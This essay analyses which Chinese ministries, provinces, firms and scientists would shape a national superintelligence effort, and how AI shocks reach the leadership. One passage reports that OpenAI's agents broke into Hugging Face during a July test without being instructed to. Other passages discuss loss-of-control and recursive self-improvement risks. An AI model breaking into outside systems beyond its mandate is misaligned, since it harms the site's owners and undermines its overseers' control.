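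Officials at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology have the largest stake in ordinary, useful AI. They and the finance ministry oversee a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8.2 billion), and provinces that want a share must usually contribute their own money. Their manufacturing plan sets a target of three to five general-purpose industrial models and a thousand industrial agents by 2027. In December the ministry announced that over 30% of large industrial companies now use AI, and that it would encourage research on brain-inspired AI and "world models", which predict how their surroundings will change. 24 часа's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърли 1,2 трилиона* (2026) reports that the ministry will concentrate on chips and basic algorithms. These officials fear foreign control of the supply chain. They would want to build superintelligence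 through the companies they already supervise, and they would probably defend the factory programmes against any attempt to take their chips.

The science ministry has less money to give industry because a 2023 reorganisation moved its responsibility for high-tech industry to the industry ministry. The science minister, Yin Hejun, was still in post on 30 October, when he led a meeting that promised to use the new whole-nation system for key technologies, according to the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. A month earlier, Yin had listed the research tasks for 2026 to 2030. According to the newspaper, the frontier fields included AI, quantum technology and biomanufacturing, and the topics for basic research included "intelligent scientist systems". AI that does science is close to what American laboratories are trying to build, but Yin's list also included crop breeding and weather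 forecasting, so it is weak evidence of urgency. When he spoke about AI's dangers in September, the examples the newspaper printed were misuse of data and invasion of privacy. A national superintelligence project would be the ministry's best chance to recover influence, and the ministry would probably ask for one organised around state laboratories.

### Regulators, diplomats, spies and soldiers

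The Cyberspace Administration decides which chatbots the Chinese public may use. Zhuang Rongwen, who headed it in April 2026, told a summit in Hong Kong that digital technology is a double-edged sword, China Review News reports, a common view among Chinese officials. In Shanghai, people close to the regulators told Alvin Wang Graylin, another Asia Society contributor, that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. The administration would probably ask for tighter licensing and a say over who can use the most capable models. Even officials who don't believe in superintelligence could want this, because they would worry about an AI that could persuade people better than the Party's own media.

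The Foreign Ministry has no authority over laboratories, but it would negotiate any deal with Washington. Its minister, Wang Yi, signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization for China in July. The Shanghai-based organisation has 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy. Chinese diplomats want influence over global rules and fear that the United States will organise other countries against China, so they would favour talks, preferably in bodies where China has many supporters. They might struggle to convince colleagues at home. Chinese participants in Shanghai told Graylin that they were willing to cooperate but doubted that the Americans would honour an agreement.

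Very little is public about how China's security services think about AGI. The Ministry of State Security handles espionage and counter-espionage, and the Ministry of Public Security runs the police. Chan (2026) told Congress in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for both defence and attack. The police would also benefit from systems that track crowds or predict unrest, whether or not AGI ever arrives. If the leadership came to see superintelligence as decisive, both ministries would probably ask for secrecy measures such as vetting researchers, limiting their travel and stopping companies from publishing their models. Spies would also try to find out how far the Americans had got.

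The Central Military Commission had seven members in 2022 and now has two, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin. The October meeting promoted Zhang to the Politburo, where the army had lost all its seats, but ABC Color notes that it announced nobody for the commission's vacancies. Zhang previously led the military's anti-corruption investigations, according to Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?*, and Outlook India's *China’s Politburo Explained* adds that he served in the missile force and in logistics. Nothing in this career suggests he would champion AI research. Officers would surely want first use of any powerful system, and they fear fighting an American army that has a better one. They would press for military control or at least guaranteed access, but for now Zhang is the only senior soldier who could argue for this in the Politburo. Unless Xi makes the case himself, civilians may have more influence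 over the first decisions than the military's importance would suggest.

### What provinces pay for

Provincial and city leaders control land, subsidies and much of the public money for AI. Graylin says Beijing judges them on jobs, business growth and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. Most of these leaders therefore want companies to open factories or offices in their area.

Their subsidies fit these incentives. American Affairs reports that cities typically offer vouchers covering 30 to 60% of a company's computing bill. Beijing's cover 40% if the chips are Chinese and 30% if they are foreign. Hangzhou, home to DeepSeek and Alibaba, pays a company one million yuan for making a model open source, but five million for an AI product used in manufacturing or heavy industry. A city trying to win a race to superintelligence would be unlikely to set its subsidies this way.

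Provincial leaders would welcome a shift in priority and compete for projects, because they fear losing investment to neighbouring provinces, though some would also fear mass layoffs. They would relabel many existing projects too, since a data centre or robot park can easily be presented as a superintelligence base. Beijing would risk ending up with thirty small programmes instead of the one large programme it wanted.

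### The companies

Chinese laboratories usually define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work", Graylin found, and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Eddie Wu of Alibaba went further in September 2025. In a speech at the company's cloud conference, he called AGI a certainty and said it would be only the start of a path to superintelligence. His roadmap has three stages:

1. AI learns from the record of human knowledge and acquires general reasoning abilities.
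2. AI uses tools and acts in the world to help people. Wu placed the industry at this stage.
3. AI connects to raw data from the physical world, learns from it without waiting for people to prepare the data, and improves itself until it surpasses humans.

The last stage of Wu's roadmap is close to recursive self-improvement, and he paired it with a plan for Alibaba's cloud data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022. But Wu was also selling cloud services. He predicted that only five or six giant cloud platforms would survive worldwide, and every stage requires customers to rent more computing power from one of them. He may believe all of it, and the spending is real, though modest by American standards. Alibaba would want to be the main contractor for any national programme. It would also want to avoid looking like an arm of the state, because it is lobbying Washington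 to remove it from American lists of companies with alleged military or security ties.

DeepSeek has less to lose from being close to the government. Graylin reports that it is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model. He says its valuation depends on its reputation as a national champion and the expectation of state support. DeepSeek intends to keep publishing its models' weights, and it is adding images and other kinds of input because it thinks AGI requires them. It would be a natural core for a state project, but its staff might have to give up publishing.

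The chief executives of Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and Zhipu, which makes GLM, say their mission is to reach AGI by scaling language models, according to American Affairs. The two companies depend on different hardware. Paul Triolo, writing in the same Asia Society collection as Graylin, says Moonshot has allegedly used Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia, while Zhipu has trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei chips. A programme that required Chinese chips would suit Zhipu better. Moonshot would probably ask the government to let it keep its foreign arrangements.

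ByteDance owns TikTok and Doubao, a popular Chinese chatbot, so it has more users and more cash than the start-ups. It has also started a research effort aimed at AGI. Its foreign business makes it vulnerable to any policy that ties Chinese AI companies more closely to the state, and it has strong reasons to prefer subsidies and chips to government direction.

All these companies want more computing power. Graylin found that they treat safety as compliance with rules, so few would argue for slowing down. They would resist an order to stop selling abroad, because Chinese customers pay little for text models and foreign demand has become their main source of growth. But it is unclear how much choice they would have. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), an article in the Party-run Global Times, already presents Kimi K3 as a member of the "China team".

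### The institutes and the scholars

The Chinese Academy of Sciences is the largest of the state-backed research bodies, and its Institute of Automation builds both language models and brain-inspired systems. Song-Chun Zhu's Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence was founded on the premise that language models will not lead to AGI. Both want long-term public funding for AGI and would lose out if the leadership gave the money to Alibaba and DeepSeek instead.

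Shanghai AI Laboratory, directed by Zhou Bowen, trains the InternLM models and runs OpenCompass, a platform for testing models on hundreds of benchmarks. Triolo considers the lab perhaps the most technically capable institution in China for evaluating frontier AI, because its staff know from their own work how such systems behave during training. But he found little public evidence that it can demand access to a company's model before release. If superintelligence became a strategic priority, the lab would probably seek that power, along with compute for its own models. Companies might reasonably object to a competitor examining their models.

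Ministries listen to some policy scholars who have no technical stake in AI. One is Di Dongsheng, a professor of international relations at Renmin University. His September 2025 essay, *China's AI Strategy*, compares American hopes for superintelligence to a Daoist's search for immortality. He suspects that AI may keep getting closer to the "singularity", the point at which it surpasses people and pulls ahead ever faster, but never reach it. He prefers the Chinese approach of improving one industry at a time. He wants the state to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get other countries to adopt Chinese AI, at a loss if necessary. He mainly fears unemployment. Earlier machines created jobs for drivers and mechanics, he argues, but AI will destroy jobs without creating many, and societies may divide into people who control AI and people who are controlled by it.

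Di talks regularly with officials from the NDRC and the foreign and industry ministries, so they probably hear views like his often, but his views don't show what they conclude. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German think tank, writes in her introduction to the English translation that Xi's own faith that AI can fix the country's problems is "no less messianic" than the American faith in superintelligence. If Xi did change his mind, Di could drop his scepticism about superintelligence and keep most of his programme, because exporting cheap AI makes sense under either view.

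### The dispute over how to reach AGI

The most important disagreement would be a scientific one, over whether scaling up large language models will lead to AGI. These models learn by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and developers have found that performance improves fairly predictably as they add data, parameters and compute. Many of them believe that scaling will lead to AGI, with some additions, but the senior Chinese scientists whose statements Hannas and colleagues collected doubt it.

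Zhu, the bluntest, compares China's achievements with language models to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. He says the models can't reason about causes and have no "cognitive architecture", an organised set of mental functions such as memory and planning. He wants agents that learn from little data while attempting many tasks, as a child does. This is the embodied approach, in which an agent can learn in a simulation as well as in a robot.

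Other researchers draw on how the brain works. Zeng Yi of the Institute of Automation builds networks whose artificial neurons communicate in timed pulses, as real ones do. Xu Bo, who directs that institute, and the neuroscientist Pu Muming think biological learning rules could improve or even replace backpropagation, the compute-intensive procedure by which today's models adjust their parameters after errors. Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, expects AGI to need a combination of language models, embodiment and brain-inspired methods.

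These scientists have a stake in the advice they give. Zhu and Zeng recommend the research their own institutes do, just as Moonshot's chief executive recommends scaling. Tang Jie's view is more persuasive because he founded Zhipu and designs language models. He thinks that scaling still has a long way to go but doesn't guarantee AGI, and that human-level AI will have to be embodied.

Hannas and colleagues also searched for Chinese papers that connect language models with AGI. They reviewed 63 and highlighted 24 that address the models' weaknesses. This evidence is less convincing because some of the 24, such as a survey of how models learn from examples in a prompt, are ordinary attempts to improve language models, and American researchers write similar papers. The statements by senior scientists are stronger evidence, but they all date from before 2025. Models have since become much better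 at reasoning and using tools, and some of the scientists may have changed their minds. Official support for other routes to AGI has continued anyway, as the industry ministry's December announcement shows.

### The Wuhan project

Supporters of the alternatives have had the most opportunity to try them in Wuhan. CSET describes two projects there. In May 2021 the Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a platform for general AI that would spread through the city's industry. Its main model, Zidong Taichu, handles several kinds of input and reportedly has 100 billion parameters. In November 2022 Peking University set up an institute in the same zone, with Zhu as chief scientist, to build a "large-scale social simulator".

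The simulator is a virtual society built from data about individuals, groups and public services. Researchers use it to test policies by letting simulated people interact in a three-dimensional world. One of the developers said it models millions of people. Zhu's proposed uses include monitoring people's movements and giving early warning of social problems. The developers expect the AI to learn from this contact with human life and eventually become AGI, guided by values they build in from the start. A second group of officials, those responsible for preventing unrest, might want the simulator even if it never led to AGI, because it could help them predict unrest.

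The Wuhan project shows that state institutes can get a city to host an alternative route to AGI, but not yet that the route works. CSET's view that the project could matter far more than DeepSeek's early models did goes further than the evidence. The AI computing centre that hosts Zidong Taichu had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024. That is about what 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do, if the centre uses the usual measure for AI training. American companies were then building clusters of 100,000 chips. CSET also says that a funding guide from the National Natural Science Foundation confirmed state backing for the simulator. The passage it quotes is a call for realistic simulations with many agents, which fits the project, but it doesn't mention Wuhan.

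### What a leader would fund

A leader who agreed with the scaling camp would buy or make as many chips as possible, put them in a few enormous clusters and move quickly. American export controls would be the main obstacle. A leader who agreed with Zhu would instead spend more on robots, simulators, brain science and test cities, expect a longer wait, and worry less about chips. China's factories would become an advantage. Zhu's view is one a Chinese leader would like to hear, which is a reason to treat it with caution.

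The chip shortage may also limit China's progress in embodied AI. Graylin thinks that China leads in robot hardware, but that the difficult part is software and training, which need compute that China lacks.

So far Beijing has not committed to a single route to AGI. In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that China must explore AGI by multiple paths. The Party's proposals for the new Five-Year Plan likewise call for exploring diverse technology road maps for future industries, including embodied AI and brain-computer interfaces, according to ECNS's *AI push moves innovation into everyday life* (2026). This is sensible when nobody knows which route works and there is plenty of time. If the leadership concluded that the Americans were about to build superintelligence from language models, funding every route would leave too few chips for the one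 that seemed to be winning. Scientists who had called that route a dead end would also lose much of their credibility.

### Who has won so far

Supporters of self-reliance have mostly prevailed over the AI laboratories in disputes over chips, most clearly in the limits on H200 imports. But Graylin reports that developers still train their best models largely on advanced Nvidia chips that they access through partners abroad. Officials have kept the limits but let companies work around them.

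In 2023 the Cyberspace Administration got weaker AI rules than it had proposed. Its April draft required companies to guarantee the accuracy of their training data, which no developer of a large language model could do. Later that month the Politburo told officials to value general AI. Seven agencies, including the planning, industry and science ministries, issued the final rules in July. These required companies only to take effective steps to improve their data, and exempted models that the public can't use. Loke adds that the State Council told regulators to use a light touch. The regulators kept their licensing system but lost some of its strictest demands. The Politburo's statement may not have caused the change, but this is the nearest thing to a precedent for what happens to regulators when the leadership becomes keener on AI.

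The ownership of AI start-ups is still contested. Central and local governments want shares, but companies that want to expand abroad resist because state ownership would hurt them there. The state has a stake in DeepSeek, but that may be a special case.

The dispute over open models is the most important one to follow. In July 2026, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that officials might restrict exports of advanced models and had already met large technology companies to discuss limiting foreign access, including to unreleased models. Graylin offers three possible explanations for why laboratory leaders had felt no pressure: they hadn't been told, officials disagreed, or the planned restriction was narrower than a ban on open weights. Xi favoured openness in a speech that month, and the diplomats and companies favour it too, so a ban would probably mean that the security services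 had persuaded him to change course.

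## How a technological shock reaches the leadership

China's leaders depend on other people to tell them what AI can do. They will come to believe that superintelligence is close only if someone persuades them, and most of the people in a position to do that have reasons to slant what they say.

### Who tells the leaders

The Politburo's study sessions are the most visible channel. Gao Wen, who ChinaTalk says once briefed Xi on AI, lectured at the 2018 session on AI, and Zheng Nanning lectured at the one in April 2025. A lecture lets a scientist address the whole leadership at once, but it is a slow way to warn them, because their staff must first decide that AI deserves a session. More than six years passed between the two lectures, and ChatGPT came out in that time. The staff presumably also help choose the speaker, and they are unlikely to pick someone who will tell Xi in front of his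 colleagues that his priorities are wrong.

Most information reaches the leadership through less public channels. Xinhua and other state bodies write classified bulletins for leaders, called "internal reference" reports (内参, *neican*), and ministries and state think tanks send their own papers. What Xi has been told about superintelligence through these channels is secret. Deference probably does the most harm in these channels, because the writers' careers depend on their readers. An analyst who knows that Xi wants AI in factories has little to gain from writing that the Americans may soon make the factory programme look irrelevant.

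Ministries also tend to report a new technology as a problem for their own ministry. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, gave a rare public view of how an intelligence service sees American AI when he listed six risks in the Cyberspace Administration's journal (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). The first was to "political security, institutional security, and ideological security", from hostile people who use chatbots to spread rumours. He also named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. The other risks were espionage, American technology controls, algorithms in government, and military uses. Martin's account of the six doesn't include the possibility that AI might outthink people or escape their control.

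Company founders know the technology best, but they also want the most from the state, and officials know that a founder who says AGI is near is usually asking for chips or money. Founders also have reason to be cautious about what they say. ChinaTalk reports that Li Keqiang, then premier, courted Alibaba's Jack Ma in 2013, years before regulators cracked down on the company. A founder who remembers that may prefer to talk about helping the economy.

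Foreign writing about AI can reach Chinese readers within days. On 8 September 2026 the American outlet Axios reported that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Global Times relayed the story, and two days later Guangming Online, the website of another Party newspaper, carried that version, according to David Cowhig's translation in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026). These retellings can contain mistakes. In August the columnist 余华莘, on the site Sina Finance, repeated Anthropic's claim that Claude writes over 80% of the code the company merges, but dated it to 2025 instead of June 2026. The same column summarised *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and judged its forecasts of computing infrastructure roughly on track. Columns like this don't go to the Politburo, but the people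 who write the classified reports can read them.

Many of those readers will suspect the Americans' motives. According to a New York Times article of September 2026, as summarised by the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika, Chinese technology circles call the warnings "fear marketing" and see them as a trick to stop Chinese companies overtaking American ones. A China Daily editorial, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, said the American call for a slowdown was meant to blunt China's advance, win favourable policy at home and keep investors keen. The reactions published in 2026 mostly complain that the Americans want to hold China back, but a suspicious reader could also take boasts about superintelligence as an attempt to lure China into wasteful spending.

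Confidence in the state's power may be just as large an obstacle. One person told the Times that because the Party can cut off a whole city's electricity and take away people's phones, it is hard to convince that something in a computer is a threat.

### AlphaGo, ChatGPT and DeepSeek

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at go, a board game that began in China. More than 280 million people in China watched, according to the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the Chinese champion, in a match that the authorities forbade websites to livestream. Hudson attributes the ban to fear of national humiliation. Less than two months later the State Council published its national AI plan, which set goals for 2020 and 2025 and aimed to make China the world's centre of AI innovation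 by 2030.

Hudson treats Ke Jie's defeat as the moment that mobilised the government, but the dates make this doubtful. The plan came out eight weeks later, and ministries could hardly have agreed on thirteen years of targets in that time, so officials must have been working on it before the match. Lee Sedol's defeat, about sixteen months before the plan, is a more likely trigger. The Obama administration's AI research plan, published in October 2016 between the two matches, is another possible cause. The go matches may have mattered mostly because they made AI easy to explain to leaders who knew nothing about machine learning.

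The Politburo mentioned 通用人工智能 ("general artificial intelligence") in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. ChinaTalk's Believer argues that the Politburo must have discussed human-level AI, because AGI was just about all anyone was talking about in those months. The lighter regulation of chatbots and the lack of a national project that followed fit better with a more modest reading, in which the term did not mean human-level AI.

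DeepSeek was a different kind of shock because it was a Chinese success. The company released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and within weeks its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had met both Li Qiang and Xi. The meeting with Li reportedly concerned the government's annual work report. The published report promised "the extensive application of large AI models", along with phones and computers that use AI, and repeated the previous year's mention of the AI Plus initiative. ChinaTalk's Skeptic remarks that if Liang had hoped to win the premier over to AGI, he seems to have failed. At the meeting with Xi, hardware companies such as Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD got the best seats.

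The Politburo held its study session on AI that April, and DeepSeek may well have been one reason. But Xi stressed self-reliance and applications there, and R1 could only have strengthened his confidence in both, giving him little reason to change course. Some investors were more impressed. Allen Zhu Xiaohu, who a year earlier had dismissed believers in AGI as delusional, said that DeepSeek was "almost making me believe in AGI".

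The leadership has reacted faster each time, though three cases can't establish a trend. Its reactions have not become larger, and only the slowest, to AlphaGo, led to a long-term national plan.

### Whether Beijing copies Washington

AlphaGo and ChatGPT both came from American companies, so perhaps Chinese AI policy mainly follows the American lead. Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argue something close to this in *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* They extend "mimetic isomorphism", a concept from the sociology of organisations, to national policy. It describes how organisations that are unsure what to do copy whoever seems successful, and so come to resemble one another. To test the idea, they sort papers on AI and computer science by their authors' countries, then compare Chinese and American work on volume, growth, choice of foreign partners, quality and topics. They found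 that by 2018 China no longer lagged behind the US in research topics.

If officials behaved in the same way, an American government programme for superintelligence would be one of the strongest signals Beijing could receive. But Min and colleagues mostly measure what scientists publish. Scientists in both countries read the same open papers, so their topics could converge without any official copying anything. Min and colleagues' account of policy history is also unreliable. They say that AI became an explicit focus of Chinese science policy in 2018 with the publication of "Made in China 2025", but that industrial plan came out in 2015, two years before the national AI plan. They also acknowledge that China may have been on an independent course since 2018, and later events suggest the same. American companies announced enormous clusters for AGI in early 2025, but Beijing's main AI document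 that year was a plan for wider use of AI.

### Claude Mythos and the rest of 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said was exceptionally good at finding software vulnerabilities. It gave access only to a small group of mostly large American companies. Few Chinese technology writers scoffed, although some people in China call Claude the "anti-China AI". ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* describes the mood as closer to "slightly-grudging esteem".

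Founder Park, a Chinese publication for entrepreneurs, argued that if Mythos really could find vulnerabilities at scale, Anthropic would do better to keep the model private and collect "protection money" from companies that needed defending. It added that once American companies stop selling their best models, trailing laboratories can't distil them and will struggle even to find out how they work. The article doesn't mention China outright, but its argument is a strong reason to treat the American lead as a strategic problem.

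Hacking seems to have been the officials' first worry. *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July Beijing warned of security risks in older versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that Anthropic answered that it had never authorised anyone in China to use it. In August unnamed sources told Bloomberg that officials saw models like Mythos as potential offensive weapons and questioned why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. According to *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, the version of the story carried by The Business Times, officials were drawing up possible responses, including sanctions, in case Washington acted against Chinese AI companies, but planned nothing immediate. Wu Xinbo, who directs American studies at Fudan University, tied the anxiety to a wider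 fear that American AI companies collect data and share it with their government. Chen Yixin's article came a month after the Bloomberg report and five months after Anthropic's announcement.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in early September, drew a flatter response from at least one leading business outlet. 第一财经's *AI进化速递丨OpenAI发布GPT-6 Astra模型* (2026) gave it one line at the top of a news brief that also covered a Samsung chip project and a Saudi data-centre fund. A single brief is little evidence of what officials were reading. Chinese laboratories did notice the model, and The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reports that by October they were a growing group of customers who wanted to extract its abilities. Their response was commercial and practical, as one would expect from companies a few months behind.

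During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, without anyone telling them to. No mainland official is known to have commented publicly on the break-in. *Guardrails for the machine age*, a September editorial in Hong Kong's *The Standard*, cited it when urging Xi and Trump to agree on strict containment for self-improving models. The Cyberspace Administration's new AI safety framework, published on 14 September, concentrates on autonomous agents and robots, and Martin reports that it lists "loss of control" as a core risk. Its drafters may have had Hugging Face in mind, but they had plenty of other reasons to write about agents and had probably begun before July.

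American claims that AI now speeds up AI research have had a more visible effect on official texts. The same framework says that AI shows a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", and that whether this might outrun human control "demands attention and vigilance", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*. On the day the framework came out, China Daily accused Amodei, who had raised the same danger, of a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. Global Times had called his proposal a "Cold War playbook" the day before.

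A government can believe a warning and still attack the person who gives it. The framework is a better guide to what officials think than China Daily, because a standards body writes for the companies that have to follow its advice, while China Daily publishes in English, largely for foreigners. Brian Tse, who heads the consultancy Concordia AI, says in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently. CNA finds that Chinese policymakers generally treat AI as powerful but governable.

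In November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, used stronger words, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. According to the post, though, some Chinese readers take the term as a looser "intelligence burst", and the article may express only the journal's own view and doesn't call for a slowdown.

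Chinese developers talk about self-improvement much more cheerfully. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are coming to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

Within a few months, the idea that AI might improve itself beyond human control had entered a national framework and the Party's leading journal, mainly as a danger for regulators to manage. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) wrote in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and these reactions are consistent with that assessment.

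### Censorship as an indicator

Changes in censorship might show up before changes in official texts. Researchers suggested this in 2025 after examining nine Chinese-language media items about AI 2027, an American scenario in which AI overtakes people within about three years. Most of the items appeared within days of the scenario's release in April. The most prominent, an article that ran on both Sina Finance and the news site The Paper, reproduced the scenario's timeline with everything about China removed. A video account posted 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with two of its writers and cut the part about a race with China. A blogger who labelled the scenario science fiction kept the parts about Taiwan and the theft of American models, and got 24 views. The scenario's website stayed open to readers in China.

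The researchers suspect that writers censored themselves, and that the state didn't bother to censor them because so few people were paying attention. The main exception was a thread on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, which had about 155,000 views and many complaints about anti-China bias. As a test, the researchers propose that if the leadership came to see AGI as a matter of national security, censors would probably block foreign forecasts more consistently, discussion at home would become more uniform, and officials would supply an approved line on China's own abilities and ambitions.

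The test is easy to run, but the results are hard to interpret. Nine items are a small baseline, and an outsider can't tell an author's caution from an editor's rule or an order from above. Censors could also tighten controls because stories of doom were upsetting people, or because a summit was near. The results for 2026 are mixed. Guangming Online carried the Anthropic researchers' extinction warning, and the Sina Finance column wrote openly of a technological contest between states, so foreign forecasts still circulate. The September editorials sound like an approved line, since two state newspapers made almost the same accusation on consecutive days, but they were about American motives and didn't reveal what Beijing intends to build.

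### Whether talk of a race could start one

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, thinks Americans might cause the shift themselves. He calls the story of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because it misdescribes China and partly because repeating it could make it come true. One of his co-authors sets out the case in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. American companies have long cited the Chinese threat when asking for money and lighter rules. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one of them later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Fear of China getting to AGI first also shaped policy. The Biden administration restricted chip exports in October 2022, and Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by saying that the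 United States is in a race for global dominance.

Even Chinese officials who doubt that superintelligence is possible might read that plan, conclude that the United States intends to build it first and use it against them, and start a programme as insurance. Rendall and colleagues call this a security dilemma, in which each side's precautions frighten the other, and they advise Washington to avoid provoking a race. Talk of a race may also weaken people in China who would argue against one. At the 2025 World AI Conference, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America heard a Chinese participant say that the Action Plan had made it very hard to advocate safety guardrails in China.

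Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks it plausible that AI will at some point give a country a lasting lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his list of the assumptions this requires, including that AI can speed up AI research and that the leader can then hold or widen its lead indefinitely. But he objects to people acting as if the United States and China were already racing for it. There is some historical support for his view, because China's 2017 plan alarmed the US government, and American fears of losing an AI race took hold after it was published.

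Beijing seems to respond more to what machines can do than to what Americans say about them. People could watch AlphaGo and try ChatGPT and R1, and officials worried about Mythos because of what it could break into. Talk on its own has had much less visible effect. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that the Party would wake up to AGI, and later that year a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach it first. Yet in 2026 Transformer still found no concerted move by the Chinese government to pool compute. If Chinese readers dismiss much American talk as marketing, it is unlikely to prompt much of a response.

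This reply is more convincing about what would make the leadership pay attention than about what the leadership would then conclude. Officials saw Mythos as a weapon, although they could have seen it as a tool for repairing software. That was probably in part because the company that built it campaigns for chip controls against China and wouldn't let Chinese users have it. Talk of a race may matter most when officials are looking at a real capability and need to decide what it is for.

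The next demonstration may come from a Chinese model. Tang Jie of Zhipu told Elon Musk in June 2026 that China would have a model as capable as Mythos by the end of the year. In one scenario in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Zhipu releases such a model for anyone to download, and a few days later security professionals discover that it can find unknown vulnerabilities as well as Mythos. They rush to tell laboratories and policymakers in both countries. Officials in Beijing could test the claims themselves and could not dismiss the model as American marketing.

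## How the party-state turns a priority into a programme

If Xi decided that superintelligence mattered more than his other technological goals, ministries, provinces and companies would have to turn that decision into budgets and working machines. China has sometimes done this very well, as when it tested an atomic bomb about nine years after deciding to build one. It has also done it badly, and the most relevant example is an AI "megaproject" that paid for dozens of small studies.

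### From a speech to a budget

A priority usually becomes public as a phrase in a speech by Xi or in a Politburo readout. Party branches in the ministries and provinces then hold meetings to study the phrase, and officials work out what it requires of them.

A central commission decides which tasks the phrase covers. For technology, that is the Central Science and Technology Commission, headed by Ding Xuexiang, which Naughton et al. (2023) describe as overseeing all aspects of science and technology policy. Cheung (2025), in *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, explains that it replaced four "leading small groups", including one that the premier chaired. The commission works almost in secret. Nobody announced its first meeting, in the summer of 2023, but a department of the science ministry reported that its staff had studied the meeting's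 "spirit". A Beijing city office later disclosed that the commission had met three times by the start of 2024. Foreigners might also learn of a decision on superintelligence from a minor office months after it was made.

The State Council then publishes a full plan, which for AI Plus came 17 months after the initiative appeared in the premier's annual work report. One of the plan's targets is for AI devices and agents to reach 90% penetration by 2030. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati treats such numbers as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts. Chongqing put nearly the same figure in its own plan.

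Ministries turn the plan into funding programmes. The science ministry invites universities, institutes and companies to apply for money. NSF SECURE Analytics' *China Refocuses Its Science and Technology Ecosystem on Innovation and Security* (2025) calls the ministry the commission's "executive arm and public face". The ministry's main research programme spent 76 billion yuan (about $10.6 billion) on 69 projects between 2016 and 2020, according to Xiao and Xu's *(Re)Centralization* (2024).

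Much of the money has to come from the provinces. Local governments have spent more on science and technology than the central government since 2007. In 2021 the ministry asked provinces to contribute one yuan for every two of its own to the projects they run jointly. A year later it asked them to match its contribution. Provinces want influence in return. In the first of these projects, on network technology, researchers from outside Guangdong needed permission from Guangdong's science office before they could apply to lead certain tasks. Xiao and Xu found that most of the later projects concern farming in poorer provinces, and that Shanghai takes no part.

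Provinces are keener when they can attract business. In December 2023, eight months after the Politburo first promoted 通用人工智能 ("general AI"), Inner Mongolia held a contest for applications of it that drew more than 120 companies, Johnson reports. Inner Mongolia is one of the eight national computing hubs, so it had an interest in finding customers for its data centres. The Anhui contest followed days later.

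Beijing also tests policies in selected places before extending them. The science ministry began naming AI pilot zones in 2019, starting with the capital, and by September 2023 China also had 22 "national centres of technological innovation", which connect research with industry. CRRC, the state-owned train maker, was supposed to invest 14.2 billion yuan over five years in one of the earliest centres, for high-speed rail. But the centre was a non-profit and CRRC couldn't invest without an assured return, so it withheld the money and construction suffered. In 2021 the central government rewrote the rules and gave local governments the main responsibility for paying.

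This kind of correction is normal. Inspectors and auditors find a problem, the centre changes the rules, and sometimes officials go to prison. In the same year, a separate fund for commercialising research got new rules that replaced many of the earlier rewards with penalties for corruption. But the innovation centres had started in 2017, so a fairly basic mistake about who would pay lasted up to four years. If officials took as long to notice a mistake in a superintelligence programme, it could fall several generations of models behind.

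### Bargaining, and what Xi has changed

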